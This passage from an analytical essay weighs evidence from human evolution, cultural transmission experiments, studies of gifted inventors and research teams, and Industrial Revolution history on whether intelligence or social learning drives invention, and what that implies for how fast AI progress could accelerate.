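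Pope could reply that animals without language can pass on only a few particular habits. That seems plausible, but then the important event may have been the invention of language, or of some other special way of sharing ideas. Such an invention might appear suddenly, and we can't rule out that AI has an equivalent still to come. Pope's conclusion that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution depends on understanding why humans advanced so rapidly, and we don't understand that well enough.

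AI may also waste more of what it learns than Pope allows. When a language model works out something new in one conversation, the result is usually unavailable in the next unless someone has saved it. Millions of copies might therefore solve the same problem separately. If developers found a reliable way to combine what the copies learned, the gain could be large, although Pope's calculation gives no reason to expect anything close to 100,000-fold.

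### How a small change could have had a large effect

A simple model shows why it is so hard to tell whether brains or culture made the difference. Suppose each generation keeps a share *f* of the existing knowledge. It also discovers *g* units of new knowledge for every unit that already exists, plus a small amount *a* that people would discover even if they started from nothing. If the current stock of knowledge is *K*, the next generation has

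(*f* + *g*)*K* + *a*

If *f* + *g* is below 1, knowledge stops growing when it reaches *a*/(1 − *f* − *g*). With *f* at 0.94 and *g* at 0.05, the limit is 100*a*. If *f* rises to 0.96, the sum becomes 1.01 and there is no limit. A population that starts with nothing then has about 170*a* after 100 generations, which is only 1.7 times the first population's limit. After 1,000 generations, it has about two million times *a*.

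Better teaching or language would raise *f*, better reasoning would raise *g*, and either could push their sum above 1. So the enormous difference between humans and chimpanzees doesn't imply an enormous difference in their brains or in their ability to share knowledge. The model also fits the long delay before farming, because growth of 1 per cent per generation is hard to notice at first.

Human knowledge is already growing, so AI wouldn't be the first to cross this threshold. Raising the sum from 1.01 to 1.02 would roughly double the growth rate, which is a much smaller change than removing a fixed limit on knowledge. But machines might also shorten each generation, which would speed up growth even with *f* and *g* unchanged, except where discoveries have to wait for experiments.

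### What each account implies about AI

If a modest improvement in brains caused the human takeoff, a modest improvement in an AI's design could also have very large effects. This is a reason to take Yudkowsky's scenario seriously, but not to expect the effects within days, because the human ones took thousands of generations to appear. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it an open question whether there is another important threshold above the human level, and the experiments on apes don't settle it.

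If humans pulled ahead of other apes because they could pass on knowledge, their takeoff gives little support to predictions of a sudden jump in AI. Machines already learn from a vast store of human knowledge, so gaining access to it can't cause a future jump. They could still become much better than people at sharing what they learn, which might lead to very fast progress.

If humans pulled ahead of other apes because they stumbled on a special invention such as language, then such inventions are possible. But we can't estimate from this how likely an AI is to find another one, because we have only one example and no record of the species that came close to making one.

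A fast takeoff could still happen for reasons unrelated to human evolution. Pope describes two ways it could happen. AI systems could do more and more of the research that improves AI, or they could collect new data in a field such as bioengineering much faster than human scientists do. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than the one from biological evolution to human culture, but even a much smaller jump could be hard to handle. If AI allowed people to make ten years of scientific progress in one, governments and companies would have very little time to adapt, although the change would be tiny beside a 100,000-fold increase.

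## Whether larger and better connected groups invent more

If people invent mainly by learning from one another, large groups should generally have better technology than small ones, and a group that loses touch with its neighbours should fall behind. Muthukrishna and Henrich say several independent experiments and evidence from the field support this. Most of the experiments do, but archaeologists and anthropologists disagree about whether the field evidence does.

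### What Tasmania lost

Henrich designed his 2004 model to explain an apparent decline in the Tasmanians' tools after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that the decline happened. They know of only one kind of artefact that the Tasmanians gave up, a pointed bone tool. The Tasmanians probably stopped making it about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the sea had isolated them.

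Henrich's model doesn't explain why the Tasmanians would forget how to make bone points but remember how to build canoes, because in the model the difficult skills are lost first. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is much harder.

Henrich, Boyd and seven co-authors replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the details of the Tasmanian case for another paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. But one of their arguments may apply to bone points. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows at all, and their skill at shaping bows and feathering arrows becomes useless. A tool that is easy to make could therefore disappear because people had lost a difficult skill that went with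 it. Bone points might have been for sewing warm clothes, for example. Supporting this explanation would require evidence of what the Tasmanians used the points for and which difficult skill they lost.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people who become less skilled have to give up a technique. Suppose a village catches 100 fish a day with nets, until a disease kills some of its best fishers and the survivors catch only 90. With fewer people to feed, they might keep using the nets, or practise more, instead of switching to line fishing, which is simpler. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys technology.

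### Islands, farmers and foragers

A single island can't show whether population matters in general. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time Europeans first arrived. They chose islands because earlier studies had looked at peoples on continents, where nobody knew how much contact neighbouring groups had.

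The researchers counted each island group's tools and the working parts of each tool. In examples from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. The islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had several times as many tools as the smallest groups, and its tools were about twice as complex. But the sample has only ten island groups, so one as large as Hawaii can strongly influence the result.

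A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 small farming and herding societies around the world. Differences in population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools they had and 39 per cent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. The risk of running out of food made no clear difference.

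Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortages usually explains how elaborate tools are better than population size does. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that a study of North American foragers found more elaborate tools among those who faced a greater risk of shortages. Specialised equipment is presumably worth more to people who will starve if a hunt fails. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two supported population size, the two studies of islanders and food producers. Four of the other six found that only risk mattered.

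Henrich and colleagues object to this tally. They say it counts much the same data several times, that one of the six studies didn't test the theory at all, and that Vaesen and colleagues left out eight relevant studies. Their main objection is that the studies of foragers measured the number of people living in one place, while the theory concerns the number who share knowledge, which can be far larger. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried and met every year for communal rituals. Some of the Californian groups in the dataset used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this with counting the kinds of tool in different American cities. A small city has much the same tools as a large one, because people in both can buy the same things.

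The population figures are also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the source that most of the negative studies used with a careful review of the historical records. The two sources agreed on only one of 15 Californian groups. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one gave 360 people and the other 3,900. Random errors like these would hide a real effect, so the negative results are weak evidence against the theory.

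Negative results aren't evidence for the theory that larger and better connected groups invent more just because the theory can explain them. If researchers can always answer a negative result by saying that the true population was larger than the census suggests, no census can refute the theory. They need to measure contact between groups first and then predict which groups will have more tools. Kline and Boyd's study of islands came closest to this, because an ocean limits contact more than a valley does.

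Specialisation also complicates the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets better at making tools than someone who also has to farm and fish. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies took this into account. Henrich and colleagues answer that people specialise because their society has accumulated more skills than any one person could learn. A larger population helps either way, but possibly because each person can practise one thing for longer, which Henrich's model doesn't include.

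Henrich and colleagues also cite studies showing that larger cities produce more patents and have more inventors. Patents are closer to modern technology than crab traps are, but ambitious inventors may move to large cities for the jobs and investors, so the cities could be attracting inventive people as well as making people more inventive.

### Who learns from whom

Henrich's explanation also requires that people copy experts. If everyone learned only from their parents, it wouldn't matter how many other skilled people were around. Vaesen and colleagues say this is close to how people in small societies learn, and they cite several studies in which people named their parents as their main teachers.

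Henrich and colleagues reply that children learn the basics from their parents and later look for someone better. The Aka of central Africa say that they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters. Another study in the Congo Basin compared people's food taboos with those of their parents instead of asking who had taught them. The adult children's taboos no longer matched their parents' because people outside the family had changed their minds after the age of 20. So people may remember their first teacher and forget the later ones. This is a good reply, but the taboos show only that people learn from outsiders, not that they pick the most skilled.

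Henrich and colleagues describe a more direct test, a study of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The learners' results followed the lopsided curve that Henrich's model assumes, and the researcher could estimate the average loss in copying and how much the results varied. With those values, the skill could easily decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after Europeans arrived, and weavers had to begin reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

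### Arrowheads, nets and knots

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game in the laboratory to control how many people could learn from one another. They put players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw an arrowhead, which was easy and earned a little, and a fishing net, which was difficult and earned more if it worked. Over a series of turns, players could see how well the others in their group were doing and copy anyone they liked.

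The larger groups developed better designs, as Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports, and were less likely to lose the net altogether. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and claimed that larger groups had done worse. A group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to include somebody who can still make a net, and the two researchers thought the large groups had made poor use of this advantage.

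The experimenters answered in *Derex et al. reply* (2014). They estimated that a player alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the last turn. If players don't affect one another, the chance that all *n* members of a group make only arrowheads is 0.8^*n*, which is 64 per cent for a pair and about 3 per cent for a group of 16. The table compares the resulting predictions with what happened.

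| Players in each group | Number of groups | Groups predicted to make only arrowheads | Groups that made only arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.3 | 1 |

The predictions fit the results well, but they aren't independent of them. Nobody played alone, so the 80 per cent figure had to come from a statistical model of the same players. Individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, though this could have been chance. Derex and his colleagues think the table supports their theory, because they expected large groups to keep difficult skills mainly by having more people who might master them.

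That is fair, but this part of the experiment doesn't show that being in a group makes people more capable, or that numbers matter more than ability. By the same arithmetic, if each player has a 20 per cent chance of making a net, a pair has a 36 per cent chance of including a net-maker. Doubling the group to four raises this to 59 per cent. Keeping the pair but doubling each player's chance to 40 per cent raises it to 64 per cent.

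Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published a different experiment the same week. Their participants learned to use image-editing software from the work of either one or five people in the previous "generation". Over ten generations, those who learned from five people steadily improved, while those who learned from one didn't. A second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Later generations lost some of the skill, and lost it faster if they had only one person to learn from.

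Henrich's summary, in a Nature article that History News Network reposted, was that "for producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart". The experiments support the claim that being social helps, but they don't test whether it helps more than being smart, because the researchers varied how many people each participant could learn from and didn't vary the participants' intelligence. Combining the methods of five people also takes some intelligence.

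Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar benefit with jigsaw puzzles. But having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet their own planes flew no further from one generation to the next. Planes did improve when each participant learned from only one other person, but only about as much as when someone worked alone and kept trying. The experimenters suspect that participants who saw several planes couldn't keep all the details in mind.

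The plane and software results may differ because one task is harder than the other. Henrich and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier experiment that found no effect of group size. In Henrich's model, even a small group can maintain an easy skill, so extra people add little. But task difficulty doesn't explain why having more planes to look at would do harm. People learning from a large group also need a way to filter out most of its examples.

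### When less contact helps

Muthukrishna and Henrich also expect too much contact to slow invention. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with another computer game in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to cure an imaginary virus by mixing six ingredients. To find the best cures, a group had to make two separate intermediate discoveries and then combine them.

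Students in some groups could always see everyone else's results, while students in others saw only the results from their own part of the group. None of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, but 58 per cent of the partly connected groups did, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). When one student in a fully connected group found something that worked, the others tended to copy and build on it, so the group rarely made the other discovery. Students in separate parts of a group were more likely to make different discoveries.

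The experiment was designed so that this would matter, since neither discovery was enough alone. If one promising idea had led straight to the best cure, sharing it with everyone at once would probably have been faster. Real inventors don't know in advance which kind of problem they have. A group can also get the benefit without isolation, for instance by assigning people to different approaches and having them share results later. Planning this way means reasoning about how to search, a form of intelligence that players had little chance to use in the game.

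### Whether progress requires understanding

In all these experiments, people could improve a design without knowing why it worked. If technology can advance without anyone understanding it, a machine that understands much more than people do may not advance it much faster.

Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in 2019 in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They gave participants a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a track as fast as possible. Participants worked in chains of five, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first person was shown the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting.

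The wheel is faster when its weights are close to the centre, which makes it easier to spin up, and putting more weight on one side can give it a better start. By the end of the chains, the wheels were considerably faster. But the last people in the chains hadn't learned why the wheels they inherited were good. When the experimenters showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, the last people did no better than the first.

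In a second set of chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person, but their wheels were no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and the people who received them tended to ignore the other. A partial explanation can therefore do some harm.

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud disagree that understanding matters so little. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2020), they argue that cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and how they act on one another. Someone who sees that a flint cuts hide because it is hard and sharp can look for other hard, sharp things, and can tell which of a toolmaker's movements are worth copying. In their view, people use this reasoning to learn techniques from others, so social learning alone can't explain the growth of technology.

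Osiurak and other colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). The wheels improved again, but this time so did people's understanding of them. In a further 2022 experiment, participants received incomplete or degraded information about earlier designs. The designs still improved and became more alike over the generations, and understanding increased too. Blind copying should have spread the errors, so these participants were probably working out some of the missing information.

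The experiments with wheels therefore conflict on whether understanding grows along with performance. But if the test of understanding was sensitive enough, even one set of chains that produced better wheels without better understanding shows that performance can improve without it. The later experiments suggest that people often do come to understand what they are improving. None of the experiments shows how fast the wheels would have improved if people had understood them fully from the start. An engineer who knew the relevant physics could have found a very good arrangement in a few attempts.

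The wheel experiment was also a favourable case for progress without understanding. Its designers had already decided which parts could move, whereas the people who invented the wheel had to think of it first. Each attempt took little time, and participants then learned the wheel's exact speed. They couldn't make the wheel worse in a way that stayed hidden for years. People who process manioc get no such feedback on the cyanide in it.

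Real craftspeople seem to be somewhere in between. In a 2021 study, Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men in Tanzania about the bows they make. The men understood some of the reasons for the design but not others. This fits a history in which bow-makers sometimes reasoned their way to an improvement and sometimes kept a change simply because it worked.

Some researchers who study culture now think their field has paid too much attention to copying. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi, Derex and colleagues (2021) argue that cumulative culture depends just as much on people's ability to come up with new techniques and their willingness to abandon old ones. They cite an experiment in which bumblebees learned to pull a string to get a reward. Once one bee knew the trick, it spread to most of the colony's foragers, but hardly any bees could discover it for themselves. A bigger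 colony with the same ability to copy would still have had very few tricks to spread.

They also say that the changes people make to their techniques are better on average than random changes would be. If that is right, how fast a population invents depends on the quality of its members' ideas as well as on its size.

### From fishing nets to engineering

All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from modern engineering. Students finished the laboratory tasks quickly and everyone could see the scores, whereas a team developing a jet engine may work for years before it knows whether the design is good. The engineers also start with theories and computer models that rule out most bad designs before anyone builds them, while students designing a virtual fishing net had little to guide them except other people's nets.

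Counting tools is also a poor way to measure progress beyond a certain point. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of Inuit harpoons, which had floats attached to tire a diving seal. Adding more floats would make the harpoon more complex but eventually useless. A phone that replaces a camera, a map and a torch reduces the number of tools someone owns, but nobody would call that a loss of technology. Henrich and colleagues accept that tool counts don't work for modern cities.

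The most serious limit of these studies for the question about AI is that none of them included anyone more intelligent than a human. Like Henrich's model, they can't show what would happen if every member of the group were far better at seeing why a wheel rolls quickly, or could remember every paper plane it had seen.

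## How far intelligence and creativity explain who invents

Studies of real inventors help show how much differences in intelligence matter, which the experiments with nets and paper planes could not. Researchers took people who had sat demanding tests in their teens or at about 20 and checked years later which of them had patented an invention or made a discovery. Ability matters even among the most able 1 per cent, although most people with very high scores never invent anything.

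### Finnish conscripts

Most Finnish men take an IQ test early in their military service, at about 20. In one part, they choose the missing piece of a pattern. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen, 2017) matched the men's scores on this part to patents and to their parents' incomes. It estimated that a high score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor almost five times as much as having a high-income parent did. The effect persisted in comparisons of brothers close in age, so it isn't just that clever men tend to come from families that encourage invention.

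*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) nevertheless describes the Finnish correlation as relatively weak. Both descriptions can be right, because inventors are so rare. In a later Finnish sample, only 1.2 per cent of men had a patent (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023, *Parental Education and Invention*). If 4 per cent of the top tenth of scorers became inventors, and 0.9 per cent of everyone else, the top scorers would be more than four times as likely to invent, yet the correlation between being a top scorer and being an inventor would be only about 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, which here is less than 1 per cent. The score would be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular man will invent something, but the top tenth would still supply a third of the country's male inventors.

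### The top 1 per cent

Stewart-Williams argues in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that, contrary to a widespread belief, a higher IQ keeps helping beyond about 120. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. They took the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, by the age of 13. At 17, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, so the test could not have distinguished the exceptional from the able.

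In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their scores at 13. All were in the top 1 per cent in ability. Over 25 years later, the odds of holding a patent were about three times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter. Better qualifications do not seem to fully explain this difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which covers 1,586 participants, found that among people with the same level of highest degree, those who had scored higher at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

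Another 320 participants had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. About 15 per cent of them later held patents, compared with 1 per cent of the population. In a similar group of 259 from a programme at Duke University, 9 per cent did. So even in these groups, the great majority had no patent. Some used their ability in other ways. One argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and another produced 500 musicals.

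The kind of ability people have also matters. The researchers also tested 563 of the children on spatial ability, the skill of picturing shapes and how they fit together. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a patent or a scholarly publication. Lubinski and Benbow sorted these 160 into four groups: patents, and publications in science and engineering, in medicine and biology, or in the arts and social sciences. SAT scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in which group a person belonged to, and spatial ability explained another 7.5 per cent. These percentages don't measure how much people produced. Patent holders tended to be better at spatial problems than verbal ones. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) similarly conclude in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their abilities predicts in which field.

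### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

Agarwal and Gaule looked at a still more selective group, the 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Competitors solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points, and the average score was 16. Among competitors from the same country and year, each additional point went with

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics,
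- 2.6 per cent more publications,
- 4.3 per cent more citations of their work by other mathematicians.

Points on the hardest Mathematical Olympiad problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely as doctoral graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine of the 4,710 competitors won the medal.

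A high score might also cause later success by giving teenagers confidence or getting them into better universities. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they can't test this directly. They use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability at the time of the contest, whether it came from genes or from practice. Since these results come from mathematics, Kelly could accept them all and still deny that they apply to biology.

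### Whether more researchers means weaker researchers

If ability matters this much, hiring more researchers should bring smaller gains once the best people already work in research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use this idea to explain part of the fall in discoveries per American researcher. They find that the share of the workforce employed in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, and estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. In a workforce of constant size, three times as many researchers with 51 per cent of the ability would provide only about one and a half times as much research effort.

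Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay, not from IQ tests. People who left research for other work earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the decline mainly to the expansion of universities, which brought in students with less to gain from a degree. They also cite evidence that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially after the country expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002.

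The direction of the change is more believable than the figure of 49 per cent, which depends heavily on how much more unequal researchers' and graduates' pay has become since 1960. Pay may have become more unequal for reasons other than a wider spread of ability, and a researcher's salary is an imperfect guide to the value of their discoveries.

### IQ and creativity

Patents and publications measure results. Psychologists have also tried to measure creativity itself, usually with tests of divergent thinking. Such a test might ask for as many uses for a brick as possible, and examiners score how many ideas people give and how unusual they are. In Campbell's account of creativity as variation and selection, these tests mostly measure variation.

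Kyung Hee Kim's *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (2005) combined 21 studies with nearly 46,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.17 between these scores and IQ. A 2021 update by Anne Gerwig and colleagues, which covered 112 studies, found a correlation of 0.25, so IQ explains between 3 and 6 per cent of the variation in divergent thinking. Maciej Karwowski and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of real creative achievements, such as inventions and published stories, and found a correlation with IQ of 0.16, which was stronger for science than for the arts.

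The creativity version of the threshold idea holds that IQ and creativity correlate up to an IQ of about 120 and then stop correlating. Kim found no sign of this. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013) did find thresholds in tests on 297 people, but these varied with the measure of creativity: about 86 for the number of ideas, 100 for having a couple of original ones, and 120 for a high average originality. They found no threshold for creative achievement. Because the threshold varied so much with the scoring method, it probably reflects the tests more than any limit to the usefulness of intelligence.

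So people with the same IQ differ greatly in creativity, which supports Graham's view that having new ideas takes something besides intelligence. But the correlations are low partly because the tests are crude. A few minutes spent listing uses for a brick gives only a rough idea of how inventive someone is, and random errors in either test pull the correlation towards zero.

### Why studies of scientists hide the effect of IQ

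Scientists in the same department already have similar IQs, so comparing them can understate how much IQ matters. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Many people overlook it when they notice that the best scientists in a department aren't always those with the highest IQs and conclude that IQ stops mattering.

Suppose each 15 points of IQ add 10 units to a person's research output in the whole population, and that other factors, such as persistence, equipment and luck, contribute a variance of 300. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so it contributes a variance of 10², or 100. IQ then explains 100/400, or 25 per cent, of the variance in output, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

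Suppose a researcher studies only physicists, whose IQs have a standard deviation of 5. IQ then contributes a variance of only (10/3)², or about 11, while everything else still contributes 300. IQ's share of the variance falls to 11/311, or 3.6 per cent, and the correlation falls to 0.19, but 15 more points of IQ would help a physicist exactly as much as before.

*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) followed 714 graduate students from leading American science and engineering programmes for 25 years. Such a sample is suitable for finding out what distinguishes one gifted scientist from another, but not for estimating how much ability matters overall, because it includes hardly anyone of average ability. This is why Lubinski and Benbow insist on large samples, tests hard enough to distinguish among people in the top 1 per cent, rare achievements as the outcome,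 and many years of follow-up.

Selection can even make ability look harmful. For example, a laboratory might rate applicants from 0 to 10 for both ability and persistence, and hire anyone whose total is at least 12. An applicant with 9 for ability would need only 3 for persistence, while one with 5 would need 7. The less able people it hired would therefore be more persistent on average, even if the two qualities were unrelated among the applicants. A visitor might well get Kelly's impression that stubborn researchers do better than clever ones.

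### Where inventors grow up

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell and colleagues linked patent records to the tax records of about 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. In New York City, where the researchers also had school test scores, children with higher maths scores at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but the scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children.

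They attribute much of the rest to whether children grow up around inventors. Children who grew up in an area with many inventors in one technology were more likely to patent in that technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a given field if women in their area did, but male inventors made no such difference. Better schools or a general local respect for science would not explain such specific patterns. The pattern also held among people who had moved away, so jobs with local employers seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

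Finland has low inequality and free universities, so Aghion and colleagues expected parents' income to matter less there. But in their data on 1.45 million Finns, including 9,844 inventors, children of high-income parents were again about ten times as likely to invent as children of the lowest-income parents. Parents' education accounted for much of this gap. To separate the effect of education from inherited ability, the economists compared parents who had grown up at different distances from a university. Living near one makes a degree easier to get but presumably doesn't change the ability that children inherit. They found that a parent's degree made a child much more likely to become an inventor. A school reform in the 1970s, which replaced early selection with a common school for everyone, weakened this effect.

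In the same data, men were eight times as likely as women to have a patent. Men and women have about the same average IQ, so most of this gap must have other causes.

The Olympiad results show how large the effect of circumstances can be. Competitors from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries with the same score, and they published 34 per cent less. At a gain of 2.6 per cent per point, coming from a poor country reduces a mathematician's publications about as much as scoring 13 points lower. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that the competitors as a group would have published about 10 per cent more if everyone had published at the rate of those from rich countries.

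Agarwal and Gaule can't tell from their data why the gap exists. Teenagers in poor countries may train harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less talent, or they may enter it mainly to get into a good university. Weaker universities at home and better-paid careers outside research are also likely causes. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that the missing mathematicians had moved into other academic subjects.

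These findings are compatible with the evidence for intelligence. If ability and opportunity multiply each other, a talented child who never meets an inventor loses more than an average one. The earlier Finnish study found something like this, since a high IQ made more difference to men whose fathers had high incomes.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Most inventors now work with other people, so the abilities of groups may matter as much as those of individuals. In 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and three colleagues asked whether groups have something like *g*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor, which they called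 collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, about as much as *g* does in individuals.

The factor correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members (about 0.15) and more strongly with their social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to name the emotion in photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. If this is right, a team could gain more from members who listen well than from members with higher IQs.

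Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tried to repeat the result in three studies with 312 people and found nearly the opposite. They found that members' IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and for all of them after they corrected for measurement error. Taking turns made no difference. People who were good at reading eyes tended to have higher IQs, which might explain why social sensitivity had seemed so important.

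The largest analysis so far, by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), supports Woolley. They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' individual skills did. Woolley and one of her original co-authors worked on the analysis, so it isn't an independent check, but it covers far more groups than Bates and Gupta had. Both sides' results leave individual ability some role and differ on how large it is.

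None of the groups had to invent anything, and most worked together for no more than a few hours. The finding that social sensitivity matters also fits more than one of the main positions, because it counts against raw intelligence as the main driver but not against intelligence in the broad sense.

### Large and small research teams

Publication records cover real discoveries over much longer periods. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Team papers also received more citations than solo papers, and the gap grew over time. Teams have probably grown partly because researchers have become more specialised, so a project needs more of them.

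Large teams don't do everything better, however. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects to see which of them had changed the direction of later work. Their measure compares three groups of later papers:

- *i* papers cite the original paper but none of the sources it built on.
- *j* papers cite both the original and its sources.
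- *k* papers cite only the sources.

The paper's disruption score is (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*). If *i* is 6 and *j* and *k* are both 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point.

Small teams had higher scores on average, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The same pattern appeared when individual scientists moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained only by more original people preferring to work alone. The score has flaws. For example, a paper that cites few sources can look disruptive because later papers have fewer of its sources to cite alongside it. But the pattern resembles the result of the virus game, in which groups did best when their members weren't all working on the same idea.

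### What lies above the human range

The studies of gifted children and Olympiad competitors are strong evidence against the claim that very high intelligence adds little among people. The benefits continue up to roughly the top 1 in 10,000, which is nearly four standard deviations above the average. Many different trends fit the human data equally well, so the data can't be reliably extended to a machine far above that level.

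Suppose that research output doubles with each standard deviation of ability, so that someone *x* standard deviations above the average produces 2^*x* times as much as an average person. Under a rival rule, output follows almost the same path at first but can never exceed 1,000, perhaps because experiments take time:

2^*x* / (1 + 2^*x*/1,000)

| Standard deviations above average | Output if the doubling continues | Output with a ceiling of 1,000 |
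|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | 999 |

The two rules differ by less than 2 per cent at four standard deviations, which is too little for any study of human inventors to detect. At twenty standard deviations, the first rule predicts about a thousand times as much output as the second. The true relationship could also become steeper above the human range, for instance if some discoveries require holding more ideas in mind at once than any person can.

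The human data also don't separate the effects of ability from those of the encouragement and good teachers that a girl who scores highly at 13 tends to get. Comparing humans with chimpanzees extends the evidence below the human range but not above it.

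## How far manual skill and experiment limit progress

Even a very able inventor needs someone to build the invention. Leonardo da Vinci designed machines in the fifteenth century that nobody turned into working technology. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that James Watt would have done no better than Leonardo if Britain hadn't had so many skilled metalworkers to build his steam engine. Watt wrote that the main obstacle to erecting engines was always "smith-work". If a shortage of skilled hands held back Watt, it might also hold back a machine that could only think.

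### Mechanics and the textile industry

The best-known machine of the early Industrial Revolution, the spinning jenny, was a wooden device that any competent carpenter could make. Later spinning machines used metal rollers, spindles and gears that had to fit together precisely, so mill owners hired clockmakers to build them. A 1799 insurance contract valued a mill's "clockmaker's work", meaning its machinery, at £950, and the "millwright's work" that drove it at £350. France had gifted inventors too. Jacques de Vaucanson built an advanced lathe around 1750, some forty years before similar ones appeared in Britain and America, but nobody in France developed it further.

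Kelly and colleagues tested their theory on the 41 counties of England by checking whether counties that already had a lot of mechanical skill went on to employ more of their men in textiles. They had no good count of skilled men for the 1790s, so they used the 1851 census, which listed occupations by age. Most men over 60 in that year had begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. They calculated what share of those men born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers.

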